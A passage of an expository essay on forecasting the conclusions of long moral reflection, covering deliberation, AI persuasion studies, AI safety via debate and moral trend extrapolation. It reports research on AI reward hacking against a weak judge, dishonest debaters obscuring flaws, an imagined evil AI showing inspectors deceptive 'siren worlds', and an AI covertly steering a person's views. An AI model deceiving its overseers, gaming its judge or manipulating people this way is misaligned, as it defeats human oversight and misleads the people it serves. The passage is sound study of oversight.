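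A group's score for quality of reasoning can even improve because people leave. In one forum, committed climate sceptics gave up once they realised that they wouldn't prevail, and the score improved after they had gone. Pressure to agree can also come from the purpose of the meeting. British Columbia's 2004 citizens' assembly had to propose a new voting system for a referendum, and towards the end its members felt pressure to join a consensus because a united assembly would have more influence on voters.

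### When software runs the discussion

The poll that Kim studied used an online platform with automated moderation. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin uses a large experiment with a one-year follow-up to examine whether such technology could spread the benefits of deliberation to the wider public and influence how people vote.

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024, uses a language model to draft several group statements from opinions that participants write separately. The system predicts how each participant would rank the drafts and chooses the one with the best overall ranking. Participants then criticise it, and the model writes a new version.

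Because people write their opinions before seeing anyone else's, the first speakers can't start a cascade. But the system looks for wording that people will endorse, which may not best express what they would conclude after more thought. Everyone might accept "chimpanzees deserve humane treatment" without agreeing on whether the cages are humane. And if the draft leaves out a fact that only one participant mentioned, the others may never learn it. Organisers could check for this by asking everyone privately about the cages before and after the process, as well as about the statement.

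### How to make an early agreement more informative

Organisers can learn more from an early agreement if they collect each person's judgment, and her confidence in it, before anyone speaks. This prevents cascades and shows whether a quick consensus came from one confident moderate. It doesn't help with hidden profiles, because the four members who each knew a different reason to close the cages would still vote unanimously to keep them. To bring out hidden profiles, members also need to write down what they know and read one another's lists before the discussion. In the example, the combined list would show four reasons to close the cages and two to keep them.

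Comparing several groups is also better than making one group larger. If groups that begin on opposite sides and never meet end up with similar views, that is much better evidence than one group's unanimity. The evidence is stronger still if different people write each group's briefing, since a single briefing could lead them all to the same mistake. A final private question, like the one Waters and Hans asked jurors, would show how many people had agreed only in public.

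The organisers should also record the minority's reasons. About one in nine of the juries with a large first majority for conviction did not convict, and in most of those cases the minority's first votes were a better guide to the verdict than the majority's. If a weekend panel votes 10 to 2 in favour of the cages, the two dissenters' reasons are the most obvious place to look for an argument that could change the result.

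## Do persuasive framings count for too much when time is short?

Dissenters with a good argument can lose a vote because the other side presented its case better. Suppose a campaigner has 100 ways of framing the case for closing a laboratory's cages, using different photographs, stories and comparisons. After unlimited reflection, people would give all 100 the same score. A hurried panel scores each one with a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, so most scores are within 10 points of that score but a few are more than 20 away. The campaigner then uses the framing the panel scored highest.

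On average, this framing will look about 25 points better than it is, because the highest of 100 normally distributed errors is about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. If longer scrutiny cuts the error to 2 points, the excess falls to about 5. The excess also grows, though slowly, with the number of framings the campaigner tries:

| Framings tried | Excess if the error is 10 | Excess if the error is 5 | Excess if the error is 2 |
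|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| 100 | 25 | 13 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 49 | 24 | 10 |

Using only the winning framing introduces bias, even though the panel's errors average zero over all the framings and someone who checked all its scores would find no bias.

Real framings differ in merit, so choosing the winner does some good. If their true merit has a standard deviation of 5 points, the hurried panel's favourite will score about 28 points above average, but only 6 of those points will reflect merit. With an error of 2 points, the favourite will score about 13.5 points above average, and nearly 12 will reflect merit.

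A second panel could score the winning framing afresh, but this would remove only the errors the two panels don't share. If a photograph moves one hurried panel, it will probably move the other too.

### Futures chosen for how good they look

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong describes an extreme version of this problem, in which people choose between whole futures. He imagines an evil AI that must describe possible worlds honestly but can choose which ones to show its inspectors. It would look for a siren world, which seems irresistible no matter how the inspectors examine it but contains enormous suffering they will never find.

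Armstrong then considers the problem without the AI. If siren worlds are possible, a search through all possible worlds will find them too. Even without hidden suffering, the world with the highest score is likely to be what he calls a marketing world, where everything serves to impress the inspectors. People in a good world wouldn't keep announcing that they were happy, so their world might score lower than one in which they did. The idea was inspired by Christiano's proposal to let an emulated human work out what an AI should value, which could involve such a search.

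Armstrong proposes searching less. People could accept the first world that seems good enough, or consider only the futures that follow from 25 important yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million. Suppose one world in a million is acceptable and one in a trillion is a siren world. A search through 33 million would find about 33 acceptable worlds and have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of including a siren. This protection fails if someone has already selected the options for their appeal, as the campaigner did.

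### What makes a language model persuasive

Language models already select wording for its persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. In some conversations, the model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. With openly available models, this selection increased the effect on opinion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

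The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. But the claims often became less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate under this instruction and 78% under others. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive settings:

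| | Average settings | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

That works out to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. The inaccuracies seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

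Persuasion with facts can also bring people closer to the truth. In 2024, Costello and colleagues reported that talking to a language model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% for at least two months. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that belief fell even when participants thought they were talking to a human. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that the effect survived when the researchers halved the length of the AI's replies or told participants that it was trying to persuade them. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to argue without facts.

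These conversations look like good shortcuts, since the participants would probably have found the same evidence in a longer investigation. But the researchers had directed the AI towards the truth, which nobody can do for a moral question whose answer is unknown. Listeners can't be relied on to notice if the AI is leading them to the wrong answer.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied barely correlated with the share of claims that were false (0.05). The total number of claims also predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones.

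The AI's advantage depended on speed. It made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, which leaves about 23 seconds to consider each. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters they had coached.

Most of the effect wore off. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The conversations had too much influence by the drift test, because someone who had just talked to the AI could expect to lose 11 of the 13 points she had moved.

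As with the deliberative poll in Dallas, though, the later opinions aren't necessarily better, because participants may have forgotten the facts. Researchers could test this by showing them their old conversations with the false claims marked. If their opinions moved as far as they had the first time, forgetting would be the likely explanation. If their opinions barely moved, the false claims probably accounted for much of the original change.

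### Debate as a shortcut to a long examination

Another way to protect a hurried judge is to have someone argue against each persuader. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AIs to argue against each other in short statements. A human then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose a full examination of the chimpanzees' cages would take 111,111 questions arranged in a tree, as in the earlier example of HCH. One AI says that closing the cages would deprive patients of a treatment. Its opponent replies that researchers could develop the treatment by another method. The first AI says that this method failed in trials, and the opponent points to a page of the trial report that contradicts this. The judge reads only that page. The debate has followed one short path through the tree, but if the opponent is good at finding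 weak points, its choice of path is also evidence about the rest of the tree, because it would have attacked a bigger mistake if it had known of one.

The AIs can't write out the whole case because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, reasoning that is short for an AI may become impossibly long when broken into steps that a human can check. Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with limited computing power can reach correct answers to much harder problems by watching a debate than it could solve alone. But their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the mistake.

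### A flaw that neither side can find

When Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges in 2020, they found that debaters may know an argument is wrong without knowing where the flaw is (*Debate update*).

One example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors other than 1 and itself, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, because there are none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. The dishonest debater can split whichever one she challenges into two more claims.

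If a long argument has one mistake in 1,000 steps, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the argument looks to the judge just like an honest one with no mistakes.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring trick would work, because it looks so different from an honest proof. But they could construct more convincing versions for every physics question they were studying. In these versions, the debater chooses a plausible subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the argument contains several false assumptions, and the debater doesn't know which they are.

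Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments like these. An expert's long experience may justify 90% confidence, but the expert may be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

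### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and must say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She divides that subclaim further, and they continue until a human can judge the last small question. Alice gains points by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors.

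Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't reliably say which of his estimates is wrong, so she gains very little by hiding the false subclaim.

The method needs Alice's argument to be stable. If each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

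for some number ρ, which should be small. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. In an argument with ten steps that are all necessary, a 1% doubt about each can mean a 10% doubt about the conclusion, so ρ = 10.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer all her own subclaims will come out ahead on average, whatever Bob does. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice who divides each claim into only a few parts, there is a Bob who can limit her average gains without much more computing power than she has. This result doesn't require stability. A 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability because the earlier definition had caused an error in the main theorem.

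According to the theorem, a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find him, because the proof's method of constructing him requires access to the right answers. The results are averages over many questions, so they don't guarantee the verdict in any particular debate. They also assume that the human judges the last small question correctly, though in a moral debate that judgment might be a quick reaction to one photograph.

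The rules also favour some conclusions over others. A case against the cages would be stable if it rested on many separate signs of distress, but might not be if it depended on a long chain of reasoning about what freedom is worth to a chimpanzee. The protocol would reject an unstable case even if it were sound. Rejecting such cases is a sensible precaution against obfuscation, but long reflection may be most valuable for arguments of this kind.

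### How well debate works with real judges

Debate somewhat improves people's judgments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it on unfamiliar scientific topics, with about half the participants starting from a mistaken general belief. Reading a short debate between two AIs raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. Accuracy was about 50% after talking to a single AI that argued for one answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%.

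An accuracy of 58% is still low. With the earlier payoffs of +1 and −5, acting on these verdicts would lose an average of 1.54 each time. Even participants who were at least 85% confident were right only 75% of the time, so acting on their verdicts would lose an average of 0.50.

Results for AI judges were mixed. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. When seven copies of Claude discussed a debate, correct minorities gave in to the majority about twice as often as incorrect ones (16.5% against 8.6%). In panels of different models, incorrect minorities gave in more often than correct ones.

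Framing still sways judges when an opponent argues the other side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. One side in most debates used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Speaking order mattered more, with 63% of judges correct when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers had kept only tricks that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the 8.6-point average doesn't show how much rhetoric usually matters.

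Training can make the problem worse, because it rewards whatever convinces the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), a model learned to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its answers. Without an opponent, it increasingly produced wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic to argue against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer, but only when the researchers limited the critic to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time.

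The word limit restricts the search for persuasive objections only crudely, and Kenton and colleagues note that it also stops the critic from explaining complicated ones. The limit may not be enough against more capable AIs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which debate did better than three other tests of oversight, but success rates in all four fell as the overseen system became stronger.

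### An attacker who sounds like everyone else

People in an ordinary moral discussion, unlike the judge of a debate, may not know that anyone is trying to persuade them. In an online exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai imagined telling an AI assistant to talk to Christiano in Dai's name, for years if necessary, until Christiano adopted some moral theory and began spreading it to his friends. Each message would look like normal conversation about philosophy. Christiano and his own AI might not detect a mistake in the reasoning, because nobody knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth in philosophy.

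Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If an attacker's AI writes many messages and sends the one it predicts will influence him most, an equally capable AI on his side can predict the same influence. His AI should estimate what he would conclude after idealized reflection, and treat his current opinion only as evidence about that. If his AI has all the attacker's information, the attacker can't predict which way a message will move its estimate. A message that predictably changes Christiano's opinion just makes that opinion weaker evidence of what he would conclude after reflection.

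But his AI sees only the message that arrives, not the ones the attacker discarded. Suppose the attacker drafts 20 natural-sounding messages each time and sends the one that most favours the theory. If the drafts would move Christiano by random amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 will move him about 1.9 points. Four such messages will move him about 7.5 points, whereas four ordinary messages would typically move him about 2 points in either direction. Christiano expected a defender to notice such a pattern after a few messages.

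But if the theory is true, honest conversation might also move him steadily towards it. Christiano accepted that his AI might be unable to tell the two cases apart when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know but he and his AI don't. Moral discussion probably often depends on such knowledge, since learning from other people's experience is one of the main reasons to have it. His reply is convincing for threats and factual tricks, but it leaves much of Dai's worry unanswered.

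Dai also saw a danger in using AI filters as a defence. If the filters flag unexpected changes of mind as signs of manipulation, people will hesitate to share such changes, and humanity's moral progress will depend on which changes the filters predict. Christiano preferred to postpone most moral deliberation until after the dangerous period of AI development. Until then, people could tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He worried that people would keep arguing online without this protection.

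### Does more time help?

Longer reflection makes each judgment more accurate, but it also gives persuaders time to try more framings. In the first example, a hurried panel overrated the best of 100 framings by 25 points. If centuries of discussion reduced the error in each judgment to 2 points but exposed people to a million framings, they would overrate the best one by 10 points, so the extra time would still have helped. But some framings may keep misleading people however long they study them. If the error never fell below 5 points, people would overrate the best framing by 24 points even after centuries of reflection, almost as much as the hurried panel did. A siren world is worse still, because its inspectors become more convinced the longer they look, much as a self-repeating answer could take over HCH.

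Existing experiments are too short to settle which of these is more realistic. In the detective debates, participants who correctly identified the side using a trick were less likely to choose it (48%, compared with 63% of the others). More time might help more people notice the trick, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this. But a long reflection would also allow repeated persuasion. If every conversation with an AI left a lasting change of 1.9 points and these changes added up, which nobody has tested, 25 conversations would move someone almost 50 points.

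Besides allowing more time, organisers can limit each side's ability to pick its most persuasive framing. Instead of letting each side present its most effective photograph, they could ask for 20 and show the panel a few at random. They could also ask how many versions a campaign had tested, since the best of 1,000 deserves more suspicion than the best of five. If there are several separate groups, organisers could show the chosen framing to only half of the groups. If the two halves still disagreed after a month of studying the same evidence, the extra time would not have removed the framing's influence.

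## Can past moral change be extended to predict later conclusions?

Experiments on deliberation last minutes or weekends, but societies have been changing their moral views for centuries. In Britain, for example, Parliament banned bear-baiting in 1835 and began regulating experiments on animals in 1876, and the government stopped licensing experiments on great apes in 1997. Someone who wants to know what people would conclude about caging chimpanzees after long reflection could look for a trend in these changes and extend it.

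This gives her a forecast of what people will believe later. To use it as an estimate of the endpoint, she also has to assume that views change over time in the direction reflection would change them, and both the forecast and this assumption could be wrong.

### Two surveys and two futures

Suppose support for banning the cages rises from 10% to 20% between two surveys. New views often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of people to convince. A logistic curve has this shape:

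support(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, r is the speed, and m is the time at which support reaches half the ceiling. Two surveys can't determine three unknown numbers, so the forecaster has to assume one of them. Here is what happens if she assumes a ceiling of 100% or 50%:

| Survey | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 20% | 20% |
| Third | 36% | 32% |
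| Fourth | 56% | 41% |
| Fifth | 74% | 46% |

At the third survey the curves differ by four percentage points, which is about the margin of error of a poll of 500 people. By the fifth they are 28 points apart, and only one ever reaches majority support for the ban. A perfectly accurate third survey would show where support will level off, but only if the curve really is logistic, because a fashion that was about to peak could produce the same three results.

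### How often do values keep moving the same way?

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, traced the values of 40 countries through the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world similar questions for decades. They placed each country on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. They then measured how straight its path was between about 1999 and 2023:

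straightness = distance from first position to last / total distance travelled

Straightness is a country's net movement divided by its total movement, so a country that moves 0.3 units one way and then 0.2 units back has a straightness of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Only ten countries clearly kept to one direction. Six, including India, Japan and South Korea, turned back sharply, four hardly moved, and the data didn't show clearly which pattern the other 20 followed. Nearly every country still ended up more secular and more concerned with self-expression than it began, but extending a single country's latest step would often have given a wrong prediction of its next one.

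Language models seem to miss most such reversals. When Daryani and colleagues asked four models to estimate each country's answers in each survey year, the models reproduced a reversal in only 4 of 24 cases. In the ten countries where answers moved in a clear direction, the models typically showed between 45% and 68% of the real change. The questions were about the past, so the models could have already read the results.

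Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, trained models to predict how groups, such as middle-aged Chinese women with a given income and education, would answer the next wave of a survey. On questions it had seen in earlier waves, one model scored 60 out of 100 for Chinese groups when given only their demographic details. It scored 71 after training on past changes and seeing each group's previous answer, and 82 when it also received relevant news events. But those events happened between the two waves, so a forecaster at the time of the earlier wave wouldn't have known about them. Pi and colleagues also don't report the score from simply repeating each group's last answer, so we can't tell whether their method beats truncation.

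### Principles that would have put people ahead of their time

Fitting a trend to past opinions doesn't explain why they changed, so it offers little help with a new kind of question. The writer Holden Karnofsky, in *Future-proof ethics* (2022), proposes looking for principles instead. The strongest version of this idea is to find principles that would have led people in the past to reject slavery or support equal rights for women before their neighbours did, and then apply those principles to today's questions.

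Karnofsky's candidate has three parts. The first is to derive moral judgments from a few principles instead of relying on intuition about each case. Intuitions absorb the conventions and self-interest of the people around us, and it is easier to check a few principles for these distortions than many intuitions. He compares this to physics, where a person can guess how a vase will fall off a desk but needs the law of gravitation for anything unfamiliar. The other two parts are to weigh everyone's benefits and harms on one consistent scale, and to count the interests of any being that can feel pleasure or suffer.

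The best evidence for this approach comes from Jeremy Bentham (1747–1832), who held similar principles. He supported equal rights for women, the right to divorce, the abolition of slavery and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts, and he was an early advocate for animals. He couldn't have adjusted his principles to fit opinions that became common a century or more after his death, so his case is a better test than fitting a curve to past changes.

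But we remember Bentham partly because he turned out to agree with us. Suppose 100 thinkers each took a side on seven issues by tossing a coin. The chance that at least one of them would match today's view on all seven is

1 − (1 − 1/2⁷)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 54%

This is unfair to Bentham, who reasoned from stated principles and took unpopular positions. A fairer test would list all the systematic moral thinkers of his time before looking at their views, then score them all. Karnofsky himself calls the track record suggestive at most. He accepts that it may show only that people drawn to utilitarianism make good judgments, and he tempers these principles with common-sense morality.

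The principles clearly imply that chimpanzees' suffering counts, because chimpanzees can suffer, and that the suffering of patients whom the research might help counts too. The principles don't determine how much each counts, or whether losing freedom is bad for a chimpanzee that isn't suffering.

In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky responds to the common objection that future generations will merely have different views, and that there is no reason to defer to them. He answers that he cares about what people would think after learning and reflecting more. In an online discussion of the essay, a commenter warned him not to confuse this with what he will think later, because propaganda or self-serving reasoning might have misled his future self. The commenter still thought that people should probably defer to their future selves in most cases. The distinction matters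 to forecasters because they can check only what people actually come to think.

### ProgressGym

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt to turn moral history into a forecasting problem. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, nearly all of it in English. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained a copy of Llama 3, an openly available language model, on that century's text to stand in for the people of the time. They then gave each model a long moral questionnaire and summarised its answers as 19 numbers, such as the weight given to loyalty.

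An AI learner meets the centuries in order. In each one, it sees which of two answers the stand-in prefers to each question, and updates its own values. It has three tasks:

- Follow: match the values of the current century.
- Predict: match the values of later centuries, having seen only the preferences of earlier ones.
- Co-evolve: influence the stand-in's values as well as learning from them, without holding back the changes that happened historically.

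The table shows some of the results when the learner used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers.

| Learner's method | Follow (maximum 8) | Predict (maximum 45) | Co-evolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the current century's preferences | 7.0 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Extend a straight line one century ahead | 6.9 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
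| Extend a curve two centuries ahead | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Adopting the current century's values (truncation) scored best on prediction, slightly ahead of both ways of extending the trend. Extending a curve helped in the co-evolution task. It also helped with prediction under another training method, which first builds a model of people's preferences and then trains the learner to satisfy it, but all the prediction scores under that method were below 31.7. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

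The arithmetic explains why a straight line adds so little. If a preference for one answer counts as +1 and a preference for the other as −1, the forecast for the next century is

2 × this century's preference − last century's preference

A preference of +1 that hasn't changed gives 2 − 1 = 1, and one that has just changed from −1 to +1 gives 2 + 1 = 3. The method therefore gives extra weight to recent changes, but it never predicts one that hasn't begun. In a century when everyone accepted slavery, it would predict that everyone would keep accepting it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trends in old texts also don't show how entirely new moral concepts arise, though such concepts seem to have driven much of the moral change in history.

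The stand-ins are also unconvincing as historical people. When the researchers asked the 13th-century model how God and the King are related, it answered in part that "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds like a modern encyclopedia. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any medieval text, and the researchers used another modern model to translate and clean up the old documents.

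Newer models avoid the first of these problems because their developers train them only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several, with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) uses one trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, and asks people to guess its moral verdicts. Researchers could ask such a model which of its era's practices later generations would condemn, and compare its answers with what happened. Its answers couldn't come from later events in its training data, as a modern model's might. But *Chronologic* (2026) cautions that a model of old texts may not reflect how their writers thought, since the written record is a biased sample of how people behaved. Few people in the groups that later benefited from moral change had the chance to publish.

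### When the forecast changes the trend

The co-evolution task reflects a worry that AI will slow moral change by repeating people's current values back to them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how this could happen. In the model, people each gather evidence about a question and consult an AI that has learned from everyone's beliefs. They treat its opinion as independent evidence, so they count their own beliefs twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence and reinforces it.

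Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. In the model, the group is certain to settle on a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and weights of 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so slightly more trust would cross the threshold. Below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

The evidence outside the model is mixed. In simulations, 100 agents who consulted a shared authority ended up close to one extreme on all four topics, but one small language model played every part, and simulated panels often drift towards the model's own preferences. Qiu and colleagues also studied hundreds of thousands of real conversations with ChatGPT. Over time, the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages became less varied among GPT-4 users but more varied among GPT-3.5 Turbo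 users. By their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward after each of three model updates. They call this early evidence because something else might have changed at the same time.

If the loop is real, moral trends from the 2020s onward will be harder to interpret than earlier ones. A forecaster might see opinions about the cages converging and take this as a sign of where reflection leads, when they were converging because people had consulted the same few models. An AI that acted on her forecast would then strengthen the trend.

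### Why history seems to lead to us

People who say that morality has progressed are judging the past by the values they hold now. To see how misleading this can be, suppose a society has a yes-or-no view on each of many moral issues, and each view has a 10% chance of flipping in any century, for no reason at all. The share of issues on which people k centuries ago agreed with today's view is, on average,

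½ + ½ × 0.8ᵏ

This gives 66% agreement with present views five centuries ago, 82% two centuries ago and 90% one century ago. People looking back would see their ancestors getting steadily closer to the truth. But the same formula applies to the future, so a century from now their descendants will agree with them on only 90% of the issues, and will see that as progress too. *ProgressGym* has this problem because its prediction and co-evolution tasks reward resemblance to later centuries, whatever people believed then.

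The choice of examples can make extrapolation even less reliable. Lists of moral progress usually include the abolition of slavery and votes for women, which fit the idea of a widening circle of concern. They rarely include the loss of strong duties to dead ancestors and sacred animals, which many societies once recognised and most of their descendants don't. Someone who counted those changes too might conclude that moral concern had shifted rather than widened.

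One reply is that we also judge the science of 1700 by today's science, without concluding that scientific progress is an illusion. This is a fair objection to the claim that there can be no evidence of moral progress. But whether an aeroplane flies doesn't depend on what anyone believes about aerodynamics, and it is much harder to find a test of a moral view that doesn't depend on moral views. Forecasters can at least avoid picking examples to fit the trend by deciding in advance which changes to count. They could, for instance, count every change in the law on who may own property or give evidence in court, including those that reversed the trend.

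### Did reasoning cause the changes?

Even a real and lasting trend is weak evidence about reflection if something else produced it. A sceptic might argue that societies give up a practice when it is no longer profitable. On this view, the northern United States turned against slavery because it had short growing seasons and factories that needed skilled workers, and it developed moral arguments afterwards.

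Economic interest probably mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Britain abolished slavery in its tropical sugar colonies in the 1830s and paid the slave owners £20 million. There is also good evidence that circumstances affect values more generally. As Daryani and colleagues note, several former Soviet countries moved towards traditional and survival values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s. Their citizens had not obviously found better arguments for those values. If poverty can move people towards these values, wealth may explain some of the movement away from them.

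Philosophers disagree about how much reasoning contributes to moral change. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell argue that people often improve their moral views by noticing that they treat similar cases differently. For example, someone who learns that women do as well as men in demanding jobs can no longer justify excluding them, and changes her mind to be consistent.

Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, reply that the evidence doesn't show this. The studies that Kumar and Campbell cite for the power of consistency reasoning test how the order of trolley dilemmas affects people's judgments. People who first consider pushing someone in front of a trolley are more likely to judge pushing and flipping a switch the same way. Kumar and Campbell suggest that these people have noticed the similarity between the cases. But other explanations fit the results at least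 as well, and none of the studies concerns equality or inclusion. One is Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment on philosophers, cited earlier as an example of bias. The same result can't easily be both a bias that reflection should remove and an example of the reasoning that drives moral progress.

Rehren and Blunden conclude that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. Other possible causes include safer and healthier living conditions, social struggle, and experience of new ways of living. They also ask how much of a change reasoning would have to explain. Suppose acceptance of gay people rose by 50 percentage points in 50 years and reasoning caused a tenth of the rise. A forecaster trying to predict what reflection would conclude should then extend a trend of one point per decade instead of ten.

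Their argument is mainly about reasoning as a direct cause of moral change, where large numbers of people think their way to a new view. Reasoning can also work indirectly, if a few people reach a view by argument and others adopt it because of law, prestige or the wish to fit in. In that case, a forecaster might learn a lot about where reflection leads from the arguments that persuaded the first few people, such as the early abolitionists, but almost nothing from the number who followed them.

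### Could it have gone differently?

An outcome is contingent if it could easily have failed to happen. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* gives the example of *Jane Eyre*, which nobody else would have written if Charlotte Brontë hadn't. The extinction of the glyptodonts, which resembled armadillos, was less contingent, because other hunters would probably have caused it if the first ones hadn't. MacAskill thinks the abolition of slavery may have been more contingent than people assume, because it depended on an unusual campaign that might never have succeeded.

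If MacAskill is right that abolition was historically contingent, a trend that includes it is partly the result of good luck. But this doesn't imply that the conclusions of reflection also depend on the path taken to reach them. Perhaps almost anyone who thought about slavery for long enough, including from the slaves' point of view, would condemn it, even though societies could have gone on for centuries without doing so. MacAskill's argument weakens the inference from what happened to what reflection would conclude, but leaves open whether reflection would reach a definite answer.

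The philosopher Hanno Sauer offers some support for extending the trend. He argues that certain mechanisms consistently push societies towards moral improvement, so that the changes are not random even if nobody planned them. Suppose that in each century a society corrects 15% of its moral mistakes but turns 5% of its correct views into mistakes. Over time, the share of correct views will approach

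0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 75%

A society that starts with 20% correct will improve for centuries, with occasional reversals, which fits the historical record fairly well. But it will then stop at 75%. So even a reliable tendency to improve may not lead to where long reflection would end. Sauer's case also needs evidence about particular mechanisms, and the dispute over reasoning shows how hard that evidence is to get.

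### Several possible futures instead of one

Another response to these problems is to map the ways values could change instead of making a single forecast. The philosopher John Danaher has proposed a field for this, called axiological futurism. Societies might recognise new goods, count more or fewer beings as morally important, change the priority they give to different values, or change how they think goods should be distributed.

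Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, wants to limit this map to realistic possibilities. There must be some positive reason to take a possibility seriously, such as a known mechanism or a historical precedent, beyond the fact that nothing we know rules it out. He also doubts that a list of today's values can cover what might come. People clearly articulated sustainability as a value only in the last decades of the 20th century. Birth outside marriage was once a grave moral matter in England but has lost nearly all its moral significance there.

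For the chimpanzees, a map of this kind might include a future in which concern for animals keeps growing and people condemn the cages, one in which a series of pandemics makes medical research a higher priority, and one in which people come to value wildness for its own sake and object to keeping even a contented chimpanzee. Hopster suggests that when the aim is to guide decisions, we should concentrate on the realistic possibilities that would be especially harmful, as climate scientists do when they can't assign reliable probabilities. This helps in deciding what to be careful about, but it doesn't give an AI the probability it needs to calculate an expected value.

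### What would make a trend evidence about reflection?

How much a trend should change our minds depends on how likely it would have been if reflection led somewhere else:

new odds = old odds × P(trend if reflection would condemn the cages) / P(trend if it wouldn't)

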